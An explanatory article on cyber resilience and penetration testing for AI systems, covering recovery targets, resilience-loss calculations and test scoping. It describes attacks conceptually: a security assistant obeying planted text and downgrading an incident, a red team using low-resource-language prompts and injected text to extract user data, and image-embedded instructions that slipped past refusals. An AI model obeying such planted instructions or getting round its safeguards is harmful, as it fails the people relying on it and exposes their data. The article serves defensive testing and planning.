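# Cyber resilience for AI systems: recovering from successful attacks, and the limits of penetration testing

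## Cyber resilience, penetration testing and learned models

Cyber resilience is the ability of a system to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. It applies to anything that depends on computers, from a single program to a hospital or a power grid. It assumes that some attacks will succeed, so defenders have to plan for what happens after a break-in as well as try to prevent one. Penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, is the usual way to find out how well the defenses hold. Planning for break-ins and testing defenses are both harder when part of the system is an artificial intelligence (AI) model, because the model's behavior comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote.

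### The four goals and the assumption behind them

The definition comes from *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2, Revision 1. The publication turns the four verbs into four goals. An AI assistant described in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) can illustrate these goals. It works in a security operations center, the office that monitors an organization's networks for signs of attack. The assistant summarizes alerts, looks up information about threats, recommends a severity rating for each alert and can start prepared responses.

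Anticipating means staying informed and prepared. The owner of the assistant would decide in advance who sorts the alerts if the assistant becomes untrustworthy, and how to respond if the attack came through the company that supplied it. Withstanding means keeping the essential functions going during the attack, so the owner must first decide which functions are essential. This doesn't require detecting the attack because, as Ross and colleagues note, a function can survive an attack that nobody has noticed or that everybody has mistaken for user error.

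Recovering means restoring functions during and after the attack, often piece by piece. The hard part is knowing how much to trust each restored piece, and an intruder may exploit the confusion to gain a new foothold. Adapting means changing the functions, or whatever supports them, as technology, working practices and threats change.

These goals assume that a capable attacker will get in and stay. Ross and colleagues have in mind an advanced persistent threat, an adversary with expertise, money and patience who adjusts to each defense. They treat entry as a given because large systems always contain some exploitable flaw, wrong setting, gullible employee or weak supplier. The intruder can go undiscovered for months or years, or may never be found, so many of the techniques they recommend, such as redundancy and dividing a network into segments, work whether or not anyone has detected the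 attack. Owners may sacrifice less important parts of a system to save the rest. Sometimes the best they can do is slow the attacker down until the organization has finished its most important work.

This assumption is reasonable even for a small firm with a chat assistant, which a patient and well-funded adversary is unlikely to single out. Much of what an AI system reads comes from outsiders, so an attacker who can comment on a support ticket that the system reads can already reach the model.

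Prevention is only one of the eight objectives that Ross and colleagues list, and they call it "feasible under restricted circumstances". The others are preparing for trouble, continuing to operate during it, limiting damage, rebuilding, understanding what depends on what, and changing processes and designs afterwards. Resilience requires ordinary security and does not replace it.

Robustness means not failing under attack at all. An image classifier is robust against a type of tampering if it still gives the right answer when an attacker tampers with the image in that way. A system can be resilient even if its model is not robust, as long as people or simpler software can take over the essential work while someone repairs the model. Conversely, a system whose model resists nearly every attack can lack resilience if its owner has no plan for the one that succeeds. Reliability is narrower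 still, since engineers usually define it as functioning for a set period under stated conditions, which seldom include an attacker.

### What a penetration test establishes

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Special Publication 800-115) describes the conventional method of penetration testing and divides it into four phases. Testers imitate real attacks to find ways around a system's security features, often working on live systems with the tools that real attackers use.

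In the planning phase, before anyone touches the system, the owner and the testers agree on rules and goals, and management gives written approval. In the discovery phase, the testers collect information, such as which machines respond on the network and which program versions they run, and compare it with databases of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, the main part of the test, they try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect. A successful attack often gives only partial access but reveals more of the network, so the testers return to discovery and then attack again from the better position. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and produces a written plan, logs and a final report that describes the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and recommends remedies.

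Unlike a vulnerability scan, a penetration test includes an attack phase. A scanner flags weaknesses that may exist, while a tester who exploits one confirms it and shows what an attacker could do with it. The test can also reveal how skilled an attacker would need to be and whether the defenders notice the attack.

SQL injection, one of the flaws that NIST lists, shows what follows a successful attack. A customer enters a name on a web page, and the program pastes it into a database query. The tester types database commands instead of a name, and the database runs them. A developer can then find where the program fails to check its input and change it so that the database treats any input as plain text. Then the tester repeats the attack. NIST insists that a retest verifies the fix only if it is a mirror copy of the original test. Its guide also calls for finding the root cause, because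 a missing check on one page often points to a habit that has left the same flaw on others.

So the owner can conclude with confidence that a particular flaw existed, that a known defect caused it, and that the defect is gone, but can conclude much less about the system as a whole. Testers work to a timetable, unlike attackers. A test copy of a system usually differs somewhat from the live one, which can hide vulnerabilities. NIST calls any assessment a snapshot of security at one moment.

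After a retest, we can be confident that the one flaw is fixed because the developer has read the code and can see that the new check will stop other hostile commands, not just the one the tester retyped. This reasoning requires a program that people can read and that stays the same after the retest until someone deliberately changes it. People can't read a learned model this way, and many AI systems change without anyone deciding to change them.

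### How learned behavior differs from written code

In ordinary software, developers write down what the program should do in each case. Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that testers can therefore often reason directly from a captured resource, such as an administrator's password, to the harm that will follow. In a learned model, a large collection of numbers, called weights, determines how the model responds. Nobody writes these weights by hand. A training procedure adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the training examples or earn a high score. Such a model is called opaque because an engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer.

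Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses many layers of calculation, each working on the results of the layer before. To build software that recognizes stop signs, a developer supplies thousands of labeled photographs instead of writing a definition of a red octagon, and training changes the network's weights until it produces the right labels. If the finished network misreads a sign that has a sticker on it, she has no faulty line of code to correct. She can train it further on pictures of signs with stickers, but this changes weights that the network also uses for every other sign, so she has to test it again to learn what else has changed.

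In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward for its actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. For instance, a program learning a video game might see only the screen and receive the score as its reward, without being told which moves are correct. Huang and colleagues showed in 2017 that attackers can significantly reduce a policy's performance by making the same kind of small changes to images that fool ordinary classifiers. However, their attacker had great advantages, because it controlled everything the system saw at every step and knew the system's internal numbers.

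### The main attacks

Five kinds of attack on models recur throughout the subject.

- An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered so that a finished model gets it wrong. A photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice is the standard example.
- Poisoning corrupts the data or memory from which a system learns, so that its later behavior serves the attacker. Some poisoning attacks on language software, for example, shift what the model takes a word to mean.
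- A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model can behave normally, and so it can pass ordinary tests.
- Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material a language model reads, and that the model then follows as an instruction. The attacker may type it in directly, or leave it in a web page, email or document for the model to find later, which is called indirect prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the problem may never be fully fixed.
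- Weight theft is the copying of the file that holds a model's weights. The thief can run the model without the owner's controls and study it in private, and no repair to the owner's system brings the copy back.

For a fuller vocabulary, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's taxonomy of attacks and mitigations.

Prompt injection is the attack that least fits the conventional idea of a break-in. Language models usually receive their operator's instructions, the user's messages and retrieved documents as text in a shared context. In an example from Allahbakhsh and colleagues, an attacker plants instructions in material that a security assistant later retrieves. The assistant follows them, downgrades a serious incident and never passes it to a human analyst. It has failed at the job the organization installed it to do, even though the attacker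 didn't steal a password or exploit a server, every machine is in the state its owner intended, and the assistant used only its legitimate authority.

Conventional testing is still useful because AI systems run on servers, accounts and storage like any others, and a thief who wants the weights may well get in through a badly protected cloud account. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also warn against counting every model error as a penetration. Models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so a wrong answer counts only if a realistic attacker could have caused it and it stops the system from doing something it is meant to do.

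### The 2021 survey

In an early, short position paper, *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) asked how to combine resilience and penetration testing for AI. They reviewed the literature by area of use, from the military to finance, and by technique, to identify problems they planned to work on. The paper contains no experiments of its own.

Eigner and colleagues combined several NIST definitions of resilience into their own. A resilient information system reduces the size, impact or duration of disruptive events by preparing for them, by continuing to operate or quickly resuming operation, even in a degraded state, and by recovering its full capabilities within a time that suits its purpose. All four goals are recognizable in this definition. It also covers "any known or unknown changes in the operating environment", whether or not an attacker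 is involved. This matters for learned models because even an unaltered model can get worse as the world changes and its training data becomes less representative, a problem researchers call concept drift. Eigner and colleagues add that the usual measures, such as accuracy on a fixed set of test data, don't show how a model performs under attack or how it will perform later.

They expected penetration tests of AI to become more important and saw "a large gap" in the tools and in methods that take the attacker's point of view. A few proposals already existed, including *Penetration Testing Artificial Intelligence* (Tjoa, Buttinger and colleagues, 2020), which observed that testers had to fall back on black-box testing, in which they see only inputs and outputs. According to the survey's pages on military uses, testing military AI systems for backdoors is virtually impossible, so the armed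 forces must ultimately trust the vendor.

Testers have many more attack techniques than they did five years ago, but a more basic gap remains. Allahbakhsh and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that existing guidance still offers no agreed criterion for when a test of an AI system has succeeded if the testers haven't broken into anything. Their paper is conceptual and advances its own proposal, so they have some reason to find such a gap, but the security assistant supports their point. A tester looking only for unauthorized access would have reported no problems with it.

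### Opacity and self-change

Two separate difficulties stand between a penetration test of an AI system and the conclusion that such a test normally supports.

The opacity of a learned model makes it hard to get from a successful attack to a reliable repair. When a tester gets a hostile document past the security assistant, the developers can see that the attack worked but cannot tell why. They may retrain the model, reword its instructions or add a filter, and the same document may then fail. The retest shows only that this document no longer works, and a reworded version still might. With the web page, the developer knew from the code that the repair would stop other hostile commands too. White-box access, meaning access to the weights and the model's internal activity, helps testers search for attacks, but they still cannot read the weights like code.

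If an AI system changes after a penetration test, the results no longer reliably describe the system in use. The system may keep learning after release, be retrained by its owner, store memories, receive updates from its provider, or alter its own instructions and tools. Suppose the security assistant keeps notes on past incidents and passes a test on Monday. By Friday it has read several hundred more tickets, any of which may have affected how it will treat the next one. NIST advises organizations not to run an assessment while the system's security is being altered, and suggests that a penetration test once a year may be enough. Both recommendations depend on long periods without changes, and an assistant that writes to its memory every hour has no such periods.

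Opacity and self-change often occur together, but either can occur alone. An image classifier whose weights never change after release is opaque but stable. A blocklist that adds an address whenever enough users complain is readable but changes all the time, and an attacker can poison it with false complaints. The distinction matters in practice because owners can often limit self-change but have no comparable way to remove opacity. They can often switch off a system's memory, stop its learning or stay on one version of a model, if the provider allows it, though this makes the system less useful.

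## Setting recovery targets for a service that depends on AI

An owner deciding whether to switch off a system's memory or pay for a standby needs to know how much disruption the service can bear, so the owner sets recovery targets before any testing begins. The owner names the service that must continue, maps the AI components it depends on, and sets an impact tolerance, which is the largest disruption, in duration or extent, that the owner will accept. From that, the owner works out how soon each component must be restored and how much recent data or learning can be lost.

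*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a five-step method for much of this, called the AI Resilience Framework. Shelby developed it mainly for UK financial firms, whose regulators already require them to identify their important services, set an impact tolerance for each and stay within it under "severe but plausible" scenarios. The paper reports no trials of the framework, and its three worked examples are invented.

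### The service and its AI components

The service is what customers or colleagues receive, and the software is only one way of providing it. For the security assistant described earlier, the service is getting serious alerts to an analyst in time. People could do that before the assistant was introduced, and defining the service this way reminds the owner that people might have to do it again.

Shelby's first step is to list every AI component that each important service relies on, including models built in-house, included in purchased products or rented from an outside provider. The first list will probably have gaps, because vendors add AI to products the firm already uses and project teams connect models to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the register. Firms also tend to have specialists check whether a model is accurate, fair and well documented while a separate team plans for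 disruption. Shelby observes that the two groups rarely share a register, so a firm can assess a model thoroughly without planning for how to operate if it loses that model.

The next step is to rank each component by criticality (how badly its failure would hurt the service) and substitutability (how easily the service could carry on without it). A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the service could fall back on something simpler, such as manual work or fixed rules, and stay within its impact tolerance. Shelby calls a component irreducible if neither is possible. The combinations give four tiers.

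| Tier | Component | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High criticality, irreducible | Get assurances from the provider, plan for exit, tell the board, and work to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High criticality, degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Low criticality, irreducible | Contain and monitor it, and watch for it spreading into critical services |
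| 4 | Low criticality, substitutable | Ordinary monitoring and change control |

A component can change tier even if the model stays the same. In one of Shelby's cases, a chat assistant answers customers' first questions at a firm with a fully staffed contact center. The assistant belongs in Tier 2 because the staff could take over, but it moves toward Tier 1 if the firm cuts staff to save money. In another case, a firm scraps its rules for monitoring transactions and uses a machine-learning model instead, which puts the model in Tier 1 at once.

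The ranking depends on judgment, so two assessors could easily disagree about it. Shelby accepts that rating components as either critical or not is coarse, and suggests developing a numerical score for the time and effort a replacement would take. Until such a score exists, the tiers are mainly useful for deciding which components to worry about first.

### When a working model counts as failed

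Conventional tolerances are usually lengths of time. A bank might decide that its customers can go without online payments for four hours, and a monitor would start the clock when the payment server stopped responding. A compromised or drifting model keeps returning results on time and in the right format, but the results get worse. Shelby calls this silent degradation and compares it to what engineers call grey failure, in which a component is neither fully working nor fully broken.

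A firm might use a model to score credit applications while gradually moving into a new group of customers. The model still scores every application within the time limit and the availability monitors report no fault, but the scores become less and less accurate for the new applicants. If the firm's tolerance counts only hours of downtime, this decline does not breach it.

Shelby's example involves no attacker, but an attack can look the same from outside. Downtime is probably an even worse guide under attack than under ordinary drift. An attacker who has poisoned a fraud model to let certain payments through wants it to stay in service, because a crash would alert the engineers.

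Shelby's third step therefore extends the tolerance to correctness. The owner decides in advance how bad the answers can get before the model counts as failed, and sets a threshold at which the fallback takes over. To detect when the model crosses that threshold, the owner monitors the inputs for shifts and regularly tests the model on a canary set, which consists of cases with known right answers. Shelby's practical test is whether the firm would notice the failure before its customers or regulator did.

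This is hard to do with a rented model. As Shelby concedes, the customer can't see inside it and the provider may change the version without notice. A canary set still helps, since it needs only inputs and outputs, but it can easily miss a backdoor.

### Recovery time and recovery point

Two other figures are standard in planning for conventional outages but aren't part of Shelby's framework. The recovery time objective is how soon a service must be working again after a failure. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the owner is prepared to lose, measured in time. A shop that backs up its orders every night can lose up to a day of them, so it can't meet a recovery point objective of an hour.

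It helps to set one recovery time for the service and another for the AI model. A bank may need its fraud checks back within an hour, using simple rules as a fallback, while the model can take several days to return because someone has to confirm that the restored version is clean. Time spent on the fallback counts toward the impact tolerance if the fallback does the job less well. The tolerance period should start when the harm starts, even if nobody notices until later and the owner can only work out the date afterwards.

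Learned models differ most from ordinary databases in their recovery point. Suppose the bank retrains its fraud model every night on the day's payments and saves a copy each time. In theory, it can lose at most one day of learning. But if an attacker starts slipping false records into the training data and the bank takes ten days to find out, the last ten copies have all been trained on corrupted data. The newest clean copy is then ten days old, and if the bank keeps only a week of copies, it has no clean one. However often the bank saves copies, how far back it must go depends on how long an attack can stay hidden. It should therefore keep copies for longer than the longest undetected attack it is planning for.

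What a model has learned and the data it learned from can have separate recovery points. If the bank still has the raw payment records and can pick out the false ones, it can retrain an old copy of the model on the rest and recover much of what it had learned. An assistant's stored memories may be harder to rebuild if nobody kept the documents they came from. The owner should therefore set a recovery point for each thing that changes, such as the weights, the memory, the instructions and the training data.

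### Measuring the loss

A tolerance that covers correctness needs a measure that takes in how bad the answers were as well as how long the trouble lasted. Resilience loss does this. It is the area between normal and actual performance on a graph over time:

$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left(P_{\text{normal}}(t) - P_{\text{actual}}(t)\right)dt$$

Here $P$ is the owner's chosen measure of performance, $t_0$ is when the harm began and $t_1$ is when performance returned to normal. If performance stays level within each phase of an incident, the area is the sum, over all phases, of shortfall times duration.

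Suppose a bank's model normally catches 90% of attempted fraud. After an attack it catches 50%, and nobody notices for 10 days. The bank then switches to fixed rules, which catch 70%, for the 4 days it takes to restore the model. The table compares this with the same attack noticed after 2 days.

| Phase | Shortfall | Noticed after 10 days | Noticed after 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing model in use | 40 points | 10 days: 400 | 2 days: 80 |
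| Rules in use | 20 points | 4 days: 80 | 4 days: 80 |
| Total loss, in percentage-point-days | | 480 | 160 |

The bank records no outage in either case, because every request got an answer. Yet losing 480 percentage-point-days is equivalent to running no fraud checks for more than five days. If criminals attempt £100,000 of fraud a day, an extra £480,000 gets through.

The bank can also work backwards from a tolerance to a target for detection. Suppose it decides that it can bear a loss of 200. It loses 80 over four days on rules, which leaves 120. The failing model loses it 40 a day, so the bank has three days to notice the failure. The bank can also see where to spend its money, because noticing a day sooner saves 40, while finishing the repair a day sooner saves only 20.

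These figures are only as good as the choice of $P$. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) describes the area under a performance curve as the usual basis for assessing cyber resilience. It also reports an objection from the researchers Kott and Linkov, who consider such a generic definition insufficient unless it defines performance in terms of operational goals. For example, if the fraud model blocked every payment, it would catch 100% of fraud, so a sensible measure also has to count the honest customers it turns away.

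Cadet and colleagues, who work with simulated computer networks rather than AI models, deal with competing goals by weighting them. Their "resilience drop" over a window of time can be written as

$$\Delta R = \sum_i w_i \sum_j n_j\, c_{ij}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of times the attacker disrupts service $j$ in that window, $c_{ij}$ is what each disruption costs with respect to goal $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the defender gives that goal. The weights add up to one. In their example of a payroll system, the goals are keeping data secret, keeping the service available and keeping the records accurate. A theft of data counts against the login server and the database but not against the public web page.

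A bank could weight missed fraud and wrongly blocked payments in the same way. But it would have to change the formula, because $n_j$ counts disruptions that either happened or didn't, and a model that is wrong half the time needs a graded score. Cadet and colleagues also found that a single total for a whole attack hides the recovery. Dividing the attack into about ten windows showed them more clearly when the damage rose and when the defenders brought it under control.

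The fraud example leaves out the delay in discovering fraud. Banks often learn about a fraud only when a customer complains, perhaps weeks later, so they can calculate the true loss only in hindsight and need canary sets or similar checks to warn them at the time. The example also assumes that criminals attempt the same amount of fraud every day. Criminals who know that the model is failing will presumably attempt more, so a slow response would cost more than the table shows.

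### Fallbacks and shared providers

In the example, the rules still caught 70% of fraud because somebody had kept them up to date. Without them, the bank would have had to choose between leaving the failing model on, at a cost of 40 a day, and switching it off, at a cost of 90. Shelby's fourth step is to make sure that such a fallback exists, on the principle that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. It works only if the firm employs enough people, if they can still do the job without the AI, and if they practice. Where the manual process has withered away, Shelby calls the fallback fictional and treats the component as irreducible, whatever the register says. (How to build fallbacks that an attacker can't also reach is a separate engineering problem.)

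The last step is to add up the dependencies by provider. In Shelby's third case, one outside company's model runs a customer assistant, several internal office tools and a system that reads new customers' documents. Each of these may be non-critical on its own, but the firm would lose them all at once if the model became unavailable. Shelby recommends writing software so that it can call a different provider's model, avoiding features that only one provider offers, and making sure the firm can switch in practice.

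Many financial firms are exposed in this way. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Third-party AI had reached 53% of the systems that firms rated as most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts instead. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of reported model-supply relationships and the three largest cloud companies for 79% of reported cloud relationships. Firms described many of the cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace,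 but only a minority had tested their exit plans.

The comparison with 2024 is less reliable than it looks. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, and that most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms. The percentages are also based on the number of relationships and don't measure how much work depends on each one.

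Using several AI providers is common, but it doesn't guarantee that a firm can switch between them. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic, so many must have used more than one. A firm that uses one provider's model in its call center and another's in its fraud team may have no substitute for either.

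Regulators have moved further on cloud companies than on AI laboratories. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, which lets the financial authorities oversee the resilience of the services it sells to the financial sector. The Treasury first designated four cloud and technology companies. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that it later added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. None of the nine is a specialist AI laboratory, although Google and Microsoft sell access to models as well as cloud services. A bank that uses a designated supplier must still do its own planning. The FCA expects firms to keep fallback options and to understand any reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*.

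### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it on June 12. Customers had almost no warning, and Anthropic did not begin restoring the model until July 1, about 18 days later.

The cause was a legal order; nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems or corrupted the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report in which researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argues that this didn't justify a recall because less capable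 models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government's letter didn't detail its concern, so this account of the government's reasons is Anthropic's.

A tolerance applies whatever the cause, but an owner who plans only for attacks and technical faults would have missed this scenario. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that called the model about once a minute, and he lost access at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. Users saw an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order didn't cover.

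A firm that ran its customer assistant on Fable 5 and had a good map of its dependencies would have known that evening which services were affected. If it had already tested Opus 4.8 with its own instructions and canary set, it could have switched within minutes and known how much performance it would lose. To use invented figures, if the assistant resolves 80% of queries on the newer model and 74% on the older one, its resolution rate is 6 percentage points lower after the switch, a loss of 108 percentage-point-days over 18 days. With no substitute and no staff to take over, the loss is 1,440 percentage-point-days.

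The length of the suspension matters as much as its suddenness. Contact-center staff who can absorb the extra work for a weekend may not manage it for 18 days, and nobody knew at the start how long the suspension would last. Anthropic said only that it was working to restore access as soon as possible. A tolerance should therefore specify how long the fallback can last, and the owner should decide in advance when to stop waiting and move permanently to another provider.

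The episode was a fairly mild test. The model was three days old, so few firms can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A harder exercise would remove all of one provider's models. The customer's location also matters. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, many American customers might have kept their access, but a British bank would still have lost most or all of its access. The suspension corrupted no data, so it tests a recovery time objective but not a recovery point objective.

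Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, an older model, with a notice to the user. A firm that used Fable 5 to write software could therefore have had full access on July 1 and still have received some answers from Opus 4.8. It would need to run its canary set again before counting the service as recovered.

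## Planning and running a penetration test of an AI system

Testers can use most of NIST's four-phase method on an AI system, but they first have to decide what to attack besides servers and accounts, and what would count as a breach. In 2020, Tjoa, Buttinger and colleagues, from an Austrian university and the Austrian Armed Forces, proposed an early approach that starts with a risk analysis of what the business could lose, which controls it already has and what an attacker would gain. Testers then attack the model using adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool or corrupt models, and run an ordinary penetration test on the underlying platform.

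Tjoa and colleagues expect testers to use black-box methods on the model because it is opaque. Testers feed it random inputs, values close to a normal input, or extreme values, and look for unwanted results. Tjoa and colleagues still assume a well-informed attacker, who might have some of the training data or even a private copy of the system on which to try any number of inputs. If the system learns from its past decisions, they consider it vital to attack what it has learned as well.

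They described this workflow as a first draft and warned that penetration testing can never guarantee security. They also left open when an unwanted result counts as a successful attack. If random changes to a photograph make a classifier mislabel it, the error might be a serious weakness or a curiosity, depending on whether anyone could exploit it and what would happen if they did.

### What counts as a penetration

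In July 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed a new definition of penetration for AI systems. An attacker penetrates a system by making it behave in a way that violates an operational objective, provided that the attack is feasible under a stated threat model. An operational objective is an outcome that the system has to preserve even under attack. A threat model describes the attacker, including what they can and can't reach. Stealing a password or tampering with the model's weights can still count as penetration, and so can planting a sentence on a web page. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, takes a similar view. The definition of security in its *AI Security Overview* also covers manipulating a model's behavior in unwanted ways.

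The new definition excludes other results besides errors that no attacker caused. If testers get the security assistant to ignore an alert by editing its weights, they haven't shown that an outsider without access to the weights could do the same. Even when planted text changes the assistant's summary, the incident may still reach an analyst on time. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore distinguish five possible outcomes.

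| Outcome | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A feasible attack makes the system violate an objective, reliably enough to support the claim |
| Conditional penetration | The attack works only with particular settings, permissions or retrieved documents |
| Behavioral susceptibility | An attacker can change the system's behavior, but no objective fails |
| Non-security model failure | The system gets something wrong, but the testers have found no feasible attack behind it |
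| No observed penetration | The attacks they tried did not succeed under the stated assumptions |

A confirmed penetration needs a security response, while an ordinary model failure may be for the model's maintainers to handle. Mixing the two in a report makes it harder to find the errors an attacker could use.

A red team imitates attackers, but Microsoft's AI red team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, as it describes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse if an innocent user triggers it than if an attacker has to work for it. The 2026 definition doesn't count the innocent user's case as a penetration. An owner needs to know about both cases, since an impact tolerance counts the harm to a service whatever its cause, but only the attacker's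 case shows how well the system resists attack.

### Setting the objectives and the scope

Allahbakhsh and colleagues divide a test into six steps. In the first, the owner and testers write down the operational objectives precisely enough that a test can show whether the system fails them. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague. For the security assistant, the objective is that no high-severity incident is downgraded, closed or left unescalated without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. An owner who has already set an impact tolerance for the service will have done much of this work.

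Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, who had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, came to a similar starting point through practice. They recommend beginning with the possible consequences and working backwards to the attacks that could cause them. The same language model might help with creative writing in one product and summarize patient records in another, and the second product needs a much more demanding test.

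In the second step, the testers trace how the model's behavior affects each objective. The assistant's severity rating matters, but the assistant also selects evidence for the summary, ranks incidents and suppresses duplicates. A small omission from the summary might do more damage than a bad rating, because a later check might correct the rating, while the analyst has no reason to look for what is missing.

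This tracing also helps the testers choose between attacking the model alone and attacking the whole application. Testing the model alone is quicker and easier to repeat, so it suits an owner comparing several models before building anything. But an attack that works on the model alone may fail against the application, which might filter its inputs, and testers who look only at the model will miss weaknesses in everything around it. They would have missed most of the attack in one Microsoft operation, where the testers first used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the application's internal functions. The testers then planted text that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

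The scope should also include ordinary penetration testing of software dependencies and the pipelines that train and deploy the model. Microsoft's testers found a flaw that could be discovered and fixed without understanding the model. An application that used generative AI to process video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program. An attacker could upload a specially made file and get the server to send requests to internal machines that the attacker couldn't reach directly. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

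Testers can use the *AI Testing Guide* as a checklist. OWASP (2025) published its first version in November 2025. The project's files list 32 tests, with 14 for an AI system's application, 7 for its model, 6 for its infrastructure and 5 for its data. The guide covers trustworthiness, which is broader than security, so it includes tests for biased content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A system can fail several of these tests without an attacker being involved, so a penetration tester using the guide would still have to connect each failure to an attacker and an objective.

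The owner also has to authorize more than a list of machines. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the written permission to state which behaviors the testers may challenge, and whether they may plant documents, create false tickets, poison test data or trigger the system's tools. Without this detail, cautious testers may test only the servers and miss the most likely attacks. An owner who rents the model can't authorize attacks on the provider's machines, so they may have to stay out of scope.

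### Choosing the attacker and the level of access

The third step is to list every way the attacker could influence the system's behavior. In the security-assistant example, the attacker is an outsider who has no account and can't see the assistant's instructions or change its weights. But this attacker is also breaking into the organization's network, where monitoring software records what intruders do. The attacker can choose the names of the files they leave behind, the headers of their emails and the text on their websites, and the assistant may later read any of these as evidence.

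MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) can help testers avoid overlooking a route of attack. MITRE is a US nonprofit research organization, and ATLAS is its public catalog of attacks on AI systems, organized by the attacker's aim at each stage. The July 2026 version has 16 of these aims, called tactics, such as gathering information about the target, gaining initial access and stealing data. Under each tactic, it lists techniques and labels them Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized according to how much evidence there is of their use. A Feasible technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

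A team with one week might reasonably begin with the Realized techniques, but if it stops there, it tests only against attackers who copy known attacks. ATLAS also grows quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project. A test report should therefore name the version the team used. ATLAS describes what attackers do, but testers have to design the test procedure themselves. Cunningham and Dotter also describe early work on playbooks for imitating attacks, beginning with prompt injection against organizations' chatbots.

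The testers must also decide how much access to give themselves. OWASP's *AI security testing* sets out the options for adversarial inputs:

- In a perfect-knowledge attack, the testers use the model's weights to calculate which changes to an input are most likely to fool it. This fits an attacker who could obtain the weights, for instance because the developer has published them.
- In a zero-knowledge attack, they see only the outputs and keep adjusting the input. This fits an attacker who can query the system but has no copy of it.
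- In a transfer attack, they find or train a substitute model, work out an attack on that, and try it on the real one. This fits an attacker who can get hold of a similar model, or of data for the same task.

OWASP illustrates the choice with an invented system that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The testers think theft of the model is very unlikely, so they skip the perfect-knowledge attack. They try a zero-knowledge search but find nothing that is both feasible and harmful. They then train a substitute model on an existing database of horse photographs with ages, since they assume the attacker is an expert with several days to spare. Some of the inputs that fool the substitute also fool the real system, even though its weights are secret. One of these inputs has unacceptable consequences, so the system fails the test.

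OWASP ties both access and effort to the attacker in the threat model, and tells testers to stop searching once they have spent as much effort as that attacker would. (Whether testers should have more access than the attacker is a separate dispute, which depends on what each kind of result can prove.)

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, simple techniques often work as well as methods that calculate an attack from the model's weights, and sometimes better. In one case, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in a picture. The paper has no figures comparing simple and elaborate methods across the products tested, so this is an experienced team's judgment rather than a measured result. It's still a good reason to try simple attacks first. The choice of attack also depends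 on the model's abilities. Hiding instructions in encoded text is worth trying on a larger model, which may decode and follow them, but not on a small model that can't read the encoding.

### Defining failure before the test

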